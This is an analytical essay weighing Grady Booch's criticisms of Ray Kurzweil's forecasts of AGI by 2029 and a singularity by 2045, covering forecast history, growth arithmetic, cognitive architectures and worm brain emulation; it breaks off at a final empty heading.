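# Grady Booch on Ray Kurzweil and predictions of a technological singularity

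## What does Ray Kurzweil predict, and on what grounds?

The technological singularity is a predicted period when technology, driven by machine intelligence, changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. The American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil is its best-known forecaster. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI about as flexible and capable as a human across cognitive tasks, by 2029 and the singularity by 2045.

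Kurzweil began forecasting to plan his own products. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, his work on character recognition in the 1970s and 1980s led to the flatbed scanner and the first reading machine for the blind. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong. For that reason, he had begun to chart how fast processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design each product for the machines that would exist when it was ready, and he soon used the charts for more than product design.

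Grady Booch, a software engineer and historian of computing, has called these forecasts off base. In the 1990s he, Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh created the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for describing software designs. The IEEE Computer Society (2016) gave him its Computer Pioneer Award for the work that led to UML. He was chief scientist of Rational Software from 1981 until IBM bought it in 2003, the year IBM also made him an IBM Fellow, its highest technical rank. He stayed at IBM Research until December 2025, although The Pragmatic Engineer, a software newsletter and podcast, still gave his IBM title in February 2026. His historical work centres on a documentary project called *Computing: The Human Experience*. *Explaining Why Computing is Important* (Gianchandani, 2011) describes plans for a multi-part television series with a book, a website, an app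 and a curriculum. The Computer History Museum's notice for his lecture *I Think, Therefore I Am* (2013) lists war, commerce, the arts and faith among its subjects.

### Where the word comes from

In the 1950s the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about how the ever-accelerating progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind.

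The mathematician I. J. Good added the intelligent machine to the idea of a singularity in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it more likely than not that people would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

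Vinge combined Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine with von Neumann's term "singularity". He wrote that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it people would get only a glut of new technology. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge in computers, in networks together with their users, through very close links between people and computers, or through improvements to human biology. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

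Kurzweil took up the term in 2005 and changed its meaning in at least two ways, the first of which concerns timing. In Vinge's account the runaway starts with the first greater-than-human mind, and he wonders what the world will look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Kurzweil, in *A singularity q + a* (2005), calls the arrival of machines that match human intelligence and then soar past it "just the precursor". He expects that arrival in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. Someone who accepted the 2029 date but used the word in Vinge's sense would expect the singularity around 2030, and could argue with Kurzweil about it while disagreeing with him about very little.

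The second change is in what happens to humans. Vinge thought that human extinction was possible and that no one could confine a superhuman machine. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, partly through tiny robots in the bloodstream and brain, and concludes that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological". The difference is one of degree, because Vinge also discussed amplifying human minds and thought it an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence. But he doubted that a greatly amplified mind would feel much kinship with the person it had once been.

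By late 2026 several technology executives were saying that the singularity had already begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects their statements. The founders of the payments company Stripe date it from 1 January, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman say that it is here, and Jack Clark of Anthropic told the International Monetary Fund in October that it had started that year. Clark was quoting Vinge, and meant that AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow, which is a much weaker condition than the one Kurzweil set for 2045.

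### The two dates

The 2029 forecast goes back to Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, but accounts differ on what exactly he forecast. The New Republic says he predicted that an AI would pass a basic version of the Turing test by 2029, by conversing in writing so well that a judge could not tell it from a person. Discussing his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* on the radio programme Science Friday, Kurzweil said that he had predicted the Turing test "and also AGI", where a computer can do basically anything a human can do. AGI is a much higher bar, because a machine might converse convincingly and still be unable to do most of the mental work that people do.

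Kurzweil has not changed his prediction that AGI will arrive by 2029. In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of such forecasts, took a remark Kurzweil made in an interview to mean that the date had slipped to perhaps 2032. Kurzweil corrected him in an email, which Marcus (2024) published. In it Kurzweil reaffirms the 2029 date and defines AGI as "AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can". He explains that his remark was about matching the best human poets, which he says is harder than AGI and might take longer.

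His most recent dated restatement is from a January 2026 interview on Peter Diamandis's podcast *Moonshots*. TeamDay's summary of the interview, in *Why Ray Kurzweil’s 30-Year Predictions Keep Landing*, quotes him as saying, "In 1999, I predicted 2029 for AGI and I still predict 2029." He thought that systems in 2026 would remind people of AGI without convincing them, and that everyone would accept it by 2029. TeamDay adds that his definition requires expertise across thousands of fields. No educated human has that, so this test is stricter than the one in the email. It seems fairer to hold him to the email's definition, since he wrote it himself in answer to a direct challenge.

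Kurzweil has also kept to the 2045 date, but what he expects to happen then is less clear. In 2005 he said that the singularity comes when technical progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow, and that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be "one billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today". In the 2024 book, as The New Republic quotes it, he wrote that people will "extend our minds many millions-fold by 2045". In the *Moonshots* interview he defined the singularity as the point when "we'll all be at least a thousand times more intelligent", and said that the next ten years would get us there. The first figure measures a year's output of machine intelligence and the others measure the growth of human minds, so it would be wrong to say simply that he has lowered the threshold. Still, the last one taken literally puts the singularity at about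 2036, and he gives no unit for checking a thousandfold gain in intelligence.

The merger with machines remains central for Kurzweil. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him as saying in November that putting language inside a machine is "a way of us expanding who we are". The magazine also reports that he advises Subsense, a brain-computer interface company.

### The law of accelerating returns

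Kurzweil bases his predicted dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the rate of technological progress itself grows exponentially. An exponential quantity grows by repeated multiplication, rather than by repeated addition as a linear one does.

Kurzweil attributes accelerating progress to feedback. People use each generation of tools to make the next, so better tools shorten the time it takes to improve them again. Success also attracts money. In the 1940s the computer industry consisted of a handful of projects, but by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year, and its research budgets had grown accordingly. Kurzweil infers that the growth rate itself rises over time. The speed of human thought limits this process, but he expects that limit to disappear once machines design their successors, as Good also argued.

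Kurzweil thinks most forecasters go wrong because they hold an "intuitive linear" view of history, in which the future arrives at the pace of the recent past. The mistake is natural because a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. He prefers the "historical exponential" view, which assumes that the acceleration will continue too. One of his examples is the human genome. In 1990 biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it, and many doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen years. The job would take ten thousand years at a constant pace, but only fourteen if the amount transcribed doubled each year.

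Kurzweil's argument uses two growth rates. He says the overall rate of progress, which he calls the paradigm-shift rate, doubles every decade, while the power of information technology doubles about every year, multiplying by a thousand in ten years and a billion in thirty.

The slower rate produces his most quoted number, that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress. The sum is easy to reconstruct. Let the rate in 2000 be one year of progress per calendar year. Doubling every decade takes it to 2 in 2010, 4 in 2020 and 1,024 in 2100. Now count each decade as if it had run at its closing rate throughout:

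10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + ... + 1,024) = 10 × 2,046 = 20,460 years

The same method, run backwards, gives about 20 years of progress for the whole twentieth century, which is also Kurzweil's figure. It also matches his claim that a hundred years of progress would take only 25 calendar years (20 in the first decade, 40 in the second, and the other 40 in five years at a rate of eight). So this is very probably how he counted. The method overstates the total, because a decade only reaches its closing rate at the end. Opening rates would give 10,230 years and a smoothly rising rate about 14,800, but the order of magnitude would be the same.

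However, half of the 20,460 years fall in the 2090s, and the running total by 2045 is only 460. Neither the sum nor the shape of the curve can single out 2045. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" at which exponential growth turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no such point, because where it appears to bend depends on the scale of the axes. He concedes something close to this when he says that growth rates stay finite, unlike the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero. Both of his dates depend on the faster growth rate, that of computing, and on a threshold he chooses for computing to cross.

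### What he measured and what he assumed

The best-supported part of the case is the growth in how many calculations a dollar buys. Economist John Quiggin, in a 2005 review of the book that he reposted as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), saw Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, as the key to Kurzweil's AI argument. Kurzweil replies to such readings that his own data go back more than a century, well before chips existed. The New Republic puts the gain over 80 years at 20 quadrillion times, which is about 54 doublings, or one every eighteen months. That is slower than the yearly doubling he claimed in 2005, but still extraordinary.

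Kurzweil's evidence for an accelerating paradigm-shift rate is much weaker. It is a chart of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, on which the gaps between milestones shrink steadily toward the present. This pattern may arise because people remember the recent past in more detail, so any list of great events will cluster near its author's own time. Kurzweil answers that fifteen lists from different sources show the same pattern. This resolves the concern that he picked the events to suit himself, but all fifteen lists were compiled at roughly the same time and could share the same bias.

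To get from computing power to intelligence, Kurzweil estimated that 10 quadrillion calculations per second would match the function of every region of the brain, and that this much computing would cost about $1,000 by 2020. The estimate does not need to be very accurate, because with yearly doubling, an error of a factor of 100 shifts the date by less than seven years. Even the most pessimistic guess that Vinge reports from a 1992 workshop, that computers were ten orders of magnitude short of the brain, would mean a delay of about 33 years.

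Human-level AI also needs software, which faster hardware does not provide. In 2005 Kurzweil proposed developing it by copying the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, researchers had models of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, and he thought it conservative to expect models of all of them by the mid-2020s. He expected engineers to add what they learned to their existing techniques and reach human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. This forecast depends on an assumption about software and neuroscience that the hardware trend does not directly support. The large language models behind today's chatbots were developed differently, by training on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Vinge, who was not a sceptic, expected the software to involve "lots of false starts" and self-aware machines to arrive only after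 hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

The last assumption is that the trend will continue. Kurzweil admits that nobody can predict whether a given project or company will succeed, but he compares technology to a gas, whose overall behaviour is predictable even though the path of any one molecule is not. It seems to me that this comparison gives the forecast too much credibility if taken as more than an illustration.

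Kurzweil extends a curve that has held so far, without deriving it from underlying laws as physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the laws its molecules obey. When one kind of hardware reaches its limits, he expects another to take over, and he expects three-dimensional molecular circuits to be next. Vinge allowed that hardware improvement might instead level off because no one manages to automate the design work, in which case the runaway would never start. With a much milder slowdown, in which the overall rate of progress doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the same method of counting would give the twenty-first century 1,240 years of progress instead of 20,460.

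## What has Booch said against the singularity, and does the history of computing support him?

Booch's remarks naming Kurzweil are short, and most come from interviews. In those whose wording is on record, he never discusses the law of accelerating returns. He objects to the word "singularity" and to people's reasons for using it, and he points to the record of earlier forecasts. The last point matters most because it bears directly on the dates Kurzweil predicts.

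### What he has said, in order

The earliest remark dates from 2013, when Booch told BCS, the British professional body for computing, that he believed the mind was computable but that he was "not of the ilk of Ray Kurzweil", who thought it was just around the corner. He put a real understanding of the mind "a generation or two away".

In February 2014, Booch was a guest on the podcast Singularity 1 on 1. In *Enjoy the beauty of what you’re doing but also take responsibility!*, the podcast's host, Danaylov (2014), lists Booch's "take on the technological singularity" among the topics but does not say what it was.

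Booch's next statements were about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. In *I, for One, Welcome Our New Computer Overlords*, a column for the magazine IEEE Software, Booch (2015) called fears of superintelligence "at best unfounded and at worst misleading". He made the case at more length in a TED talk, *Don’t fear superintelligent AI* (2017). He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes such a machine in his book *Superintelligence* as a possible threat to all of humanity.

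Booch makes two main arguments in the talk. The first is that people teach these systems instead of programming them, and pass on their values as they do. For example, someone who trains an AI legal assistant on a body of law also gives it the sense of mercy and justice in that law. The second is that "super knowing is very different than super doing". HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, could threaten its crew only because it controlled every part of the ship, and a superintelligence would need the same control over the whole world. Booch adds that it would have to compete with human economies for resources, and that people could always unplug it.

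These arguments concern danger and have no bearing on when a singularity might happen, though people sometimes cite the talk as a rebuttal of the singularity. Booch names Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as Bostrom's supporters and never mentions Kurzweil. He sounds like Kurzweil in places, as when he speaks of a "coevolution with our machines" and says that "the humans we are today are not the humans we will be then".

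Kurzweil came up again in a 2020 BCS podcast. Runciman, who interviewed Booch for it, writes that Booch "namechecks" Kurzweil but doesn't report what Booch said about him.

Booch's fullest statement is a conversation with Marcus from early 2023, which Marcus published after both men had approved the text. Booch says that some colleagues have predicted the singularity for 2045 "with alarming precision", although the word is imprecise and full of "emotional and historic baggage". He thinks the term AGI is "just like this", and that both terms are often best used "for selling books (stares at Ray)" or for clickbait. He expected AGI in "a few generations". His estimate seems to have moved further into the future since 2013, although he was then talking about understanding the mind, which is not quite the same thing.

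In November 2025 Booch posted on Bluesky that "any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift", without naming anyone. Three months later he again criticized Kurzweil by name in Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026). When the 2014 podcast came up, he recalled that "Ray and I got into it" and said the singularity had no substance whatsoever. Later he said he goes "head to head" with people such as Kurzweil because doomerism gets a lot of press, and called Kurzweil a "nice guy" who is "off base with regards to his predictions". The transcript is machine-made and garbles several names, so the exact words are less certain than those of 2023, but the gist is the same, including the gibe about selling books.

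### Is the word too vague?

Booch complained in 2023 that people attach an exact date to an inexact event. Some of Kurzweil's own definitions support him. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* finds the 2005 book's general definition, change that irreversibly transforms human life, vaguer than earlier uses of the word. The definition in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* is even looser, describing the singularity as where computers "change our view of what's important and change who we are". By that definition, one could argue that the singularity arrived with the smartphone.

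But Kurzweil did set a numerical threshold for 2045, a billion times all human intelligence. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning from the book. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s. According to AI Impacts, he did not call that the singularity, because he thought it would not expand human intelligence enough.

The threshold is precise enough to check. Kurzweil's figure for one brain is 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains make 10^26, and a billion times that is 10^35. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, each $1,000 has to buy 10^26 calculations per second, which is a billion times the figure for the early 2030s. That gain takes 30 doublings, which at one a year would last until the early 2060s. To reach it by 2045, the doubling time would have to fall to about five months. Kurzweil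 does expect doubling times to shrink, but this is a lot to expect. The 2045 forecast is therefore less vague than Booch suggests, but checking it makes it look weaker.

The charge of vagueness is harder to sustain against the 2029 forecast. People could argue over borderline cases of "any cognitive task an educated human can" perform, but they could recognise a machine that plainly failed that test. And if AGI is too vague to reason about, then nobody, including Booch, can say that it is a few generations away or that Kurzweil's date for it is off base.

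### Selling books

Like Booch, Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* points to the money involved. It reports that executives and investors were paying as much as $25,000 each for courses at Singularity University, which Kurzweil helped to found.

A motive is a reason to give less weight to a forecaster's word, especially when there is no other evidence, but it does not refute the forecast. Kurzweil has published his charts and assumptions, so critics can attack them directly, and he has kept to 2029 through years when a nearer date would have won him more attention. Judging people by their motives would also count against Booch, who promotes his documentary in the Oxide and Friends conversation as an answer to fear-mongering about AI.

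A better version of the point, which Booch does not make, is that publishers and journalists prefer bold forecasts to dull ones, so the public hears a biased sample of what experts think. This bias is a reason not to treat Kurzweil's fame as evidence for his predictions, though it doesn't show whether they are right.

"Doomerism" is the wrong label for Kurzweil, who is an optimist. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes an audience asking him whether anyone present would live for five hundred years. "Absolutely," he replied. He said that dying before 2029 "would be a setback", but in that case he would leave instructions for robots to scan his frozen body and bring a version of him back. Booch was speaking off the cuff, answering a question about how to counter fear, and he also named Musk and Sam Altman. He probably meant people who overstate what AI will do, whether they welcome it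 or dread it.

### The forecasts that failed

Booch argued to Marcus that one group after another has thought it knew how to build a thinking machine. Norbert Wiener, who coined the term cybernetics, looked to analogue mechanisms. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote one of the first AI programs in the 1950s, looked to formal logic. Edward Feigenbaum looked to knowledge engineering, in which programmers write down the rules that experts follow. The latest group expects AGI to come from enough data and graphics processors.

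He was already telling a version of this story in a 2013 talk at the Computer History Museum. SIGCIS's *CHM lecture*, a report of the talk on a site for historians of computing, lists six phases of AI from it, including cybernetics, expert systems and statistical methods. He concluded the talk by saying that sentient devices were inevitable. He has therefore used the history only to show that people misjudge how long thinking machines will take, never to show that machines cannot think.

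Alongside the methods in this history, predictions with specific dates are easy to find. They matter because a method can disappoint without anyone having made a false prediction. Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, although Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. *Intelligence is not Artificial* adds the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1978 predicted human-level computers by 1998. In 1998 he published an essay on when computer hardware would match the human brain.

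Disappointment of this kind twice led to an "AI winter", a period when funders and researchers gave up on the field. Booch describes both in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering* (2026). The first followed a British report, presumably James Lighthill's of 1973, which in Booch's paraphrase said that the country was spending a lot of money on something that did not work. The second came after the expert systems of the 1980s. In Booch's account, nobody could build software that reasoned with more than a few hundred if-then rules. That number is too low. Some commercial systems ran on thousands of rules, but they were expensive to maintain and did not lead to general intelligence.

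One detail in Booch's account weakens his argument. Early researchers also tried neural networks, which learn from examples through many simple connected units. The first machine of this kind needed about five vacuum tubes for each artificial neuron, and the field came to regard the approach as a dead end. Booch says this was largely because the necessary computing power and algorithms did not yet exist. Both arrived later, and neural networks are now the basis of large language models. So at least one of the failed approaches was a good idea held back partly by inadequate hardware, and Kurzweil uses his charts to predict that hardware will keep getting cheaper.

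Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala systematically studied such forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They collected 257 predictions about AI and analyzed the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts. More than a third of the forecasters put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the time of writing, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those that were still open. This is good evidence that expertise had not helped people predict when human-level AI would arrive, but weaker evidence that the open predictions were wrong, because a prediction can resemble failed ones and still come true. Kurzweil's prediction is also slightly unusual among these, because his date was thirty years away when he chose it.

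A run of failed forecasts counts less against the next one than it seems to, because if something arrives only once, every earlier date predicted for it is wrong. The predictions of AGI for 1978, 1985 and 1998 are wrong whether it comes in 2029 or never.

Still, the long wait is itself some evidence. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how much. The rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely, and then updates on each year without one. After n such years, the probability of success within the next m years is

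m / (n + m + 1)

If we count from 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop gave AI its name, n was 67 at the start of 2023, when Booch and Marcus had their exchange. The formula then gives about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2029, 25% by the end of 2045, and 52% within 75 years. This crude calculation uses only the length of the wait and ignores everything known about how AI was progressing. Anyone making a forecast now should give that progress much more weight. Without other evidence, the history made confidence in AGI by 2029 unreasonable. It didn't support confidence in Booch's date either, because if "a few generations" means about 75 years, the odds that AGI would come sooner were roughly even.

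Booch has an argument for expecting forecasts to be too early. "With every step we move forward", he told Marcus, "we discover things we did not know we needed to know." Forecasters can allow for known obstacles but tend to leave out those nobody has met yet, so their estimates come out too short. This seems to me the strongest part of his case, because it gives a reason why the failures should continue. Its strength depends on how many unknown obstacles remain, which we can't learn from the historical record.

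Marcus shared Booch's low opinion of large language models but replied that a field can stand still for a long time and then move quickly once it has the key idea. His main example is genetics, where biologists wrongly thought for years that genes were made of protein. In 1944 Oswald Avery identified DNA as the genetic material, and by 1953 James Watson and Francis Crick had determined its structure with the help of Rosalind Franklin's data. Biologists worked out the genetic code and the basics of gene expression by the 1960s. By 1983, less than forty years after Avery's discovery, Kary Mullis had a method for copying DNA in quantity. Marcus also calculated that if AGI needs seven more discoveries and researchers make one a decade, it will arrive within 75 years.

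Marcus's genetics example shows that rapid success can follow a long period of failure, so AI's failure to reach AGI so far doesn't prove that AGI is far off. It also doesn't show that AI is about to have a breakthrough like the one in genetics in 1944. Marcus chose genetics knowing how its story ended, and controlled nuclear fusion would have given him an example of much slower progress. His reply also gives Kurzweil little support. Marcus was defending a prediction of AGI by the end of the century, and if progress depends on ideas that nobody can schedule, a smooth curve is a poor way to predict when AGI will arrive.

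### Rising levels of abstraction

Booch also draws on the history of software, which he sees as a steady rise in levels of abstraction. An abstraction hides detail so that a programmer can think in larger units. He said in a 2007 interview, which Runciman reprints, that dealing with complexity means moving up levels of abstraction, so he did not form this view in response to chatbots.

His favourite example is the compiler, a program that translates code people can read fairly easily into machine instructions. The first programmers wrote those instructions themselves, separately for each type of computer. In the 1950s Grace Hopper saw that software could be independent of the hardware. As Booch tells it in The Pragmatic Engineer, many of the people building the early machines objected that such programs could never be efficient. When the language Fortran appeared, programmers insisted that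 they could write more efficient code than any compiler. They were wrong, and their skill at writing machine instructions lost most of its value. But the profession grew from a few thousand people to millions, because cheaper programming made it worthwhile to write software that had been too expensive before.

Programmers then moved on to objects, which bundle data with the operations on it, and later to whole libraries and platforms that other people had written. Booch puts AI coding tools next in this series. They let someone describe a familiar kind of program in English, as if to a colleague, and they do the tedious part of the work. He expects them to change software engineering about as much as compilers did and to lead people to write more software.

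If this is right, even very capable AI need not bring a singularity, because people will keep moving up to the next level. Kurzweil's feedback argument fits the first half of this account, but the two sides disagree about whether there will always be a higher level. A compiler translates a program that a person has designed and does not choose what the program should do. Good's ultraintelligent machine would make that choice too, leaving people no higher level to move to. Booch answers that engineers also balance economic, ethical and human demands, which he says present tools do not attempt. That describes the tools of early 2026 and leaves open whether later ones could do it.

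Booch is extrapolating here, as Kurzweil does with his curves. He expects people to find work at the next level up because they always have. In the compiler story, sceptical programmers said that no machine could match their code. They knew more about programming than almost anyone alive, but they were proved wrong within a few years.

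## If the mind is computable, why does Booch think AGI is far off?

Booch agrees with Kurzweil that the mind is computable, meaning that a computer could in principle do everything a mind does. He also expects people to someday build a synthetic mind, his term for an artificial system with the whole range of mental abilities, including a sense of self. But he and Kurzweil disagree about how long this will take. Booch gave most of his reasons in the 2023 exchange with Marcus.

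The exchange probably took place in January 2023, because Marcus mentions that month's scandal over error-filled articles that the news site CNET had produced with AI. Marcus had read a tweet by Booch and, unusually, disagreed with him. Marcus thought AGI would come eventually and "quite possibly before the end of this century". Booch replied that Marcus expected it within a few decades, while he himself thought it was "more like a few generations".

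This makes the gap between them sound wider than it was. Marcus was defending a 75-year period, which would end in 2098, and three generations of 25 years also add up to 75. Both men's estimates were much further from Kurzweil's 2029 than from each other.

### What computability settles

Booch (2010) wrote in *On the Ontological Nature of Software-Intensive Systems* that if the brain is computable, it could in theory exist as software. In a footnote, he called this an open question about the Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a very simple idealised computer can carry out any step-by-step procedure. By 2013 he believed the mind was computable, and in 2023 he asserted it without argument.

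The Computer History Museum's notice for Booch's 2013 lecture names Minsky as a supporter of the view that the mind is computable and the mathematician Roger Penrose as an opponent. Penrose starts from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. He argues that human mathematicians can see that such a statement is true, so their understanding cannot consist of following a program. Critics usually reply that mathematicians can see this only if they know the system is consistent, and that nobody knows that about their own reasoning.

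If Minsky is right, a suitable program exists, but finding it might take ten years or a thousand. Booch can therefore accept that the mind is computable and reject Kurzweil's dates without contradicting himself.

The 2010 paper also contains an early version of his claim that hardware is not the obstacle. Booch cited computer scientist Ralph Merkle's estimate that the brain performs 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second. He compared this with IBM's Power7 chip, which he said could do 264 gigaflops, or about 10^30 operations per second, and asked why such a large gap remained between computing and sentient life. But 264 gigaflops is 2.6 × 10^11 operations per second. On Merkle's figures, the chip was between 38 and 38,000 times slower than a brain, so slow hardware could have been part of the answer in 2010. By 2023 the claim was more plausible, and Marcus agreed that the problems of computing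 power were "mostly solved".

### Parts without a whole

Booch expects a long wait mainly because "we still don't know how to architect these parts into a whole". In software, architecture means the important design decisions, such as which parts a system has, how they exchange information and which one takes priority when they conflict. A cognitive architecture is such a design for a mind, covering how perception, memory, reasoning, planning and action fit together. Soar, which Newell and two colleagues began in the 1980s, is a well-known example. It stores knowledge as if-then rules, and when the rules do not determine what to do next, it treats the deadlock as a new problem. Booch had studied Soar and half a dozen others. He thought that their designers all believed they had found the right architecture, but that much remained to be done.

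He arranges the parts on a spectrum that starts with intelligence, which consists of reasoning and learning. Next are consciousness and self-consciousness, which he links to memory and to theories of the world, of other minds and of oneself. The spectrum ends with sentience and then sapience, neither of which he defines. He says the work still to do includes planning, goals, choosing actions, metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and subjective experience. This is hard to read as a strict sequence. Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, could plan its own routes around 1970, and few people would call it sentient.

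Booch expected "astonishing progress" in reasoning and learning over the next few decades, including some abductive reasoning, which means forming a new theory or explanation to account for the data. He even thought people would probably build AIs with some sense of self in that time. But he saw nothing that would bring these parts of a mind together soon.

Booch has tried to design a complete system himself. *self concepts*, his online description of an experimental system called Self, presents it as an architecture for AGI that combines neural networks with explicit symbols. Self consists of many small programs called agents. Following Minsky, Booch assumes that no single agent has a mind and that mindful behaviour emerges from the group. An agent can post information on a shared "blackboard", which alerts the other agents that subscribe to information of that kind.

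Booch also drew on the roboticist Rodney Brooks for the system's layers of agents, which run from quick reactions at the bottom to deliberate behaviour at the top. Following Marcus, he gives the system 81 innate concepts, including cause, goal, part and before. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's idea of "strange loops" led him to make the basic concepts refer to themselves, so that the system can represent and act on itself.

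The description specifies precisely how agents communicate and label things, but not how they learn. The basic agent can start, stop, pause and report its status, and a programmer has to supply anything more interesting. Self is a decent example of the problem Booch describes, because its parts are clear but the mind is still supposed to emerge from them.

His argument assumes, however, that engineers must work out how to join the parts. Large language models cast doubt on this, because they can translate, summarise and write code without anyone having designed a separate part for each skill. Marcus agreed with Booch that "architecture is all", and thought that language models gave only an illusion of integration. He pointed out that they could not even check their output against Wikipedia. This was a fair criticism of ChatGPT in January 2023, but the next month Microsoft released a chatbot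 that could search the web. It still made mistakes, but connecting a language model to the web had not taken a generation.

Booch admitted that he views AI with the "bias and hubris" of a systems architect. He may well be right that integration is the hardest problem left, but he doesn't explain why not knowing how to solve it would mean that the solution will take generations.

### How much does evolution's pace tell us?

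Booch supports his long estimate by pointing to evolution, which he told Marcus took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to present-day minds. He doubted that people could solve the remaining software problems in a few decades. Biologists generally date the first neurons to more than 500 million years ago. The longer span would strengthen his argument if evolution were a good comparison, but it doesn't seem to be.

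The comparison is weak because natural selection preserves whatever helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it makes them more intelligent. A bigger brain often uses more energy than its benefits justify. Engineers can aim at a goal, copy a good design overnight and combine ideas from unrelated projects. For example, animals took hundreds of millions of years to evolve wings, while engineers needed about a century to get from George Cayley's first glider designs to the Wright brothers' aeroplane.

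Booch still held this view of the mind's origins in June 2025, when he wrote on Bluesky that embodied minds came from billions of "failed experiments and dead ends". That many failures suggests a very inefficient search, which engineers have no reason to repeat, and his own work on Self avoids doing so. He writes in *self concepts* that the system's innate concepts could evolve by themselves, but "we choose to not wait the several million years".

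How evolutionary time was divided may be more informative than the total. Animals spent most of those years evolving senses, movement and ways to stay alive, and the human line separated from that of chimpanzees only six or seven million years ago. If evolutionary time is even a rough guide to difficulty, abstract reasoning is easier to build than everyday perception and movement. This would favour Kurzweil's view on purely cognitive tasks and Booch's on tasks that involve moving around.

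### The worm

Booch's other biological example is much stronger. He told Marcus that scientists have mapped a worm's whole neural network, yet there are no "armies of armored artificial worms with laser beams". The worm, *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about fifteen years of work.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains why the diagram was not enough. The diagram records about 5,000 chemical connections between neurons but little about how strong they are or how each cell responds. Neurons also influence one another outside the wiring by releasing chemicals. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules of this kind, and no simulation had yet included them. When researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light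 and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the signals often differed from predictions based on the diagram. No one had recorded 90% of a worm's neurons at once, so modellers lacked the data to fill the gaps.

Worm simulations have nevertheless improved. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, produced a virtual worm that could crawl, but its nervous system sent signals to the body and received none back. BAAIWorm, from 2024, added this feedback, with 136 model neurons, 96 muscles and simulated surroundings. *From small brains to smart machines*, a review from March 2026, describes how neural activity in such a model contracts the muscles, which move the body, and the surroundings then provide new input. *The embodied brain* (2026), a survey of the field, highlights that BAAIWorm reproduces the zigzag path worms take toward something attractive, but real worms also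 learn, sleep and search for mates.

In October, Rosen, Gaurav and Yi put a model of the worm *C. elegans*, with all 302 of its neurons, on a single Intel chip (*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi*, 2026). Their models ran 514 to 1,211 times faster there than on the standard simulator, which shows that computers can easily run a model of this size. They checked the results against that simulator rather than a living worm, so the experiment doesn't show that the model behaves like the animal.

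Forty years after the wiring diagram, nobody has built a complete artificial worm, and the main obstacle is missing knowledge rather than computing power. This is what Booch meant by discovering "things we did not know we needed to know". It also counts heavily against Kurzweil's 2005 plan to reach human-level AI by copying the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues judge that mouse and human brain emulation are at the proof-of-concept stage.

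Some of the delay has other causes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm is also hard to simulate because many of its neurons use graded signals, whereas most animals' neurons fire distinct pulses. Models based on the fruit fly's wiring diagram have already predicted how its neurons respond during feeding and grooming, although the fly has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm.

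The worm example matters much less for AGI in general, because developers can build capable AI without copying a brain. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when nobody could simulate a worm. The worm shows that copying a nervous system is harder than its wiring diagram suggests, but we can't learn much from it about how long it will take to build AGI by training language models or by some other method.

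### "It's never just a matter of software"

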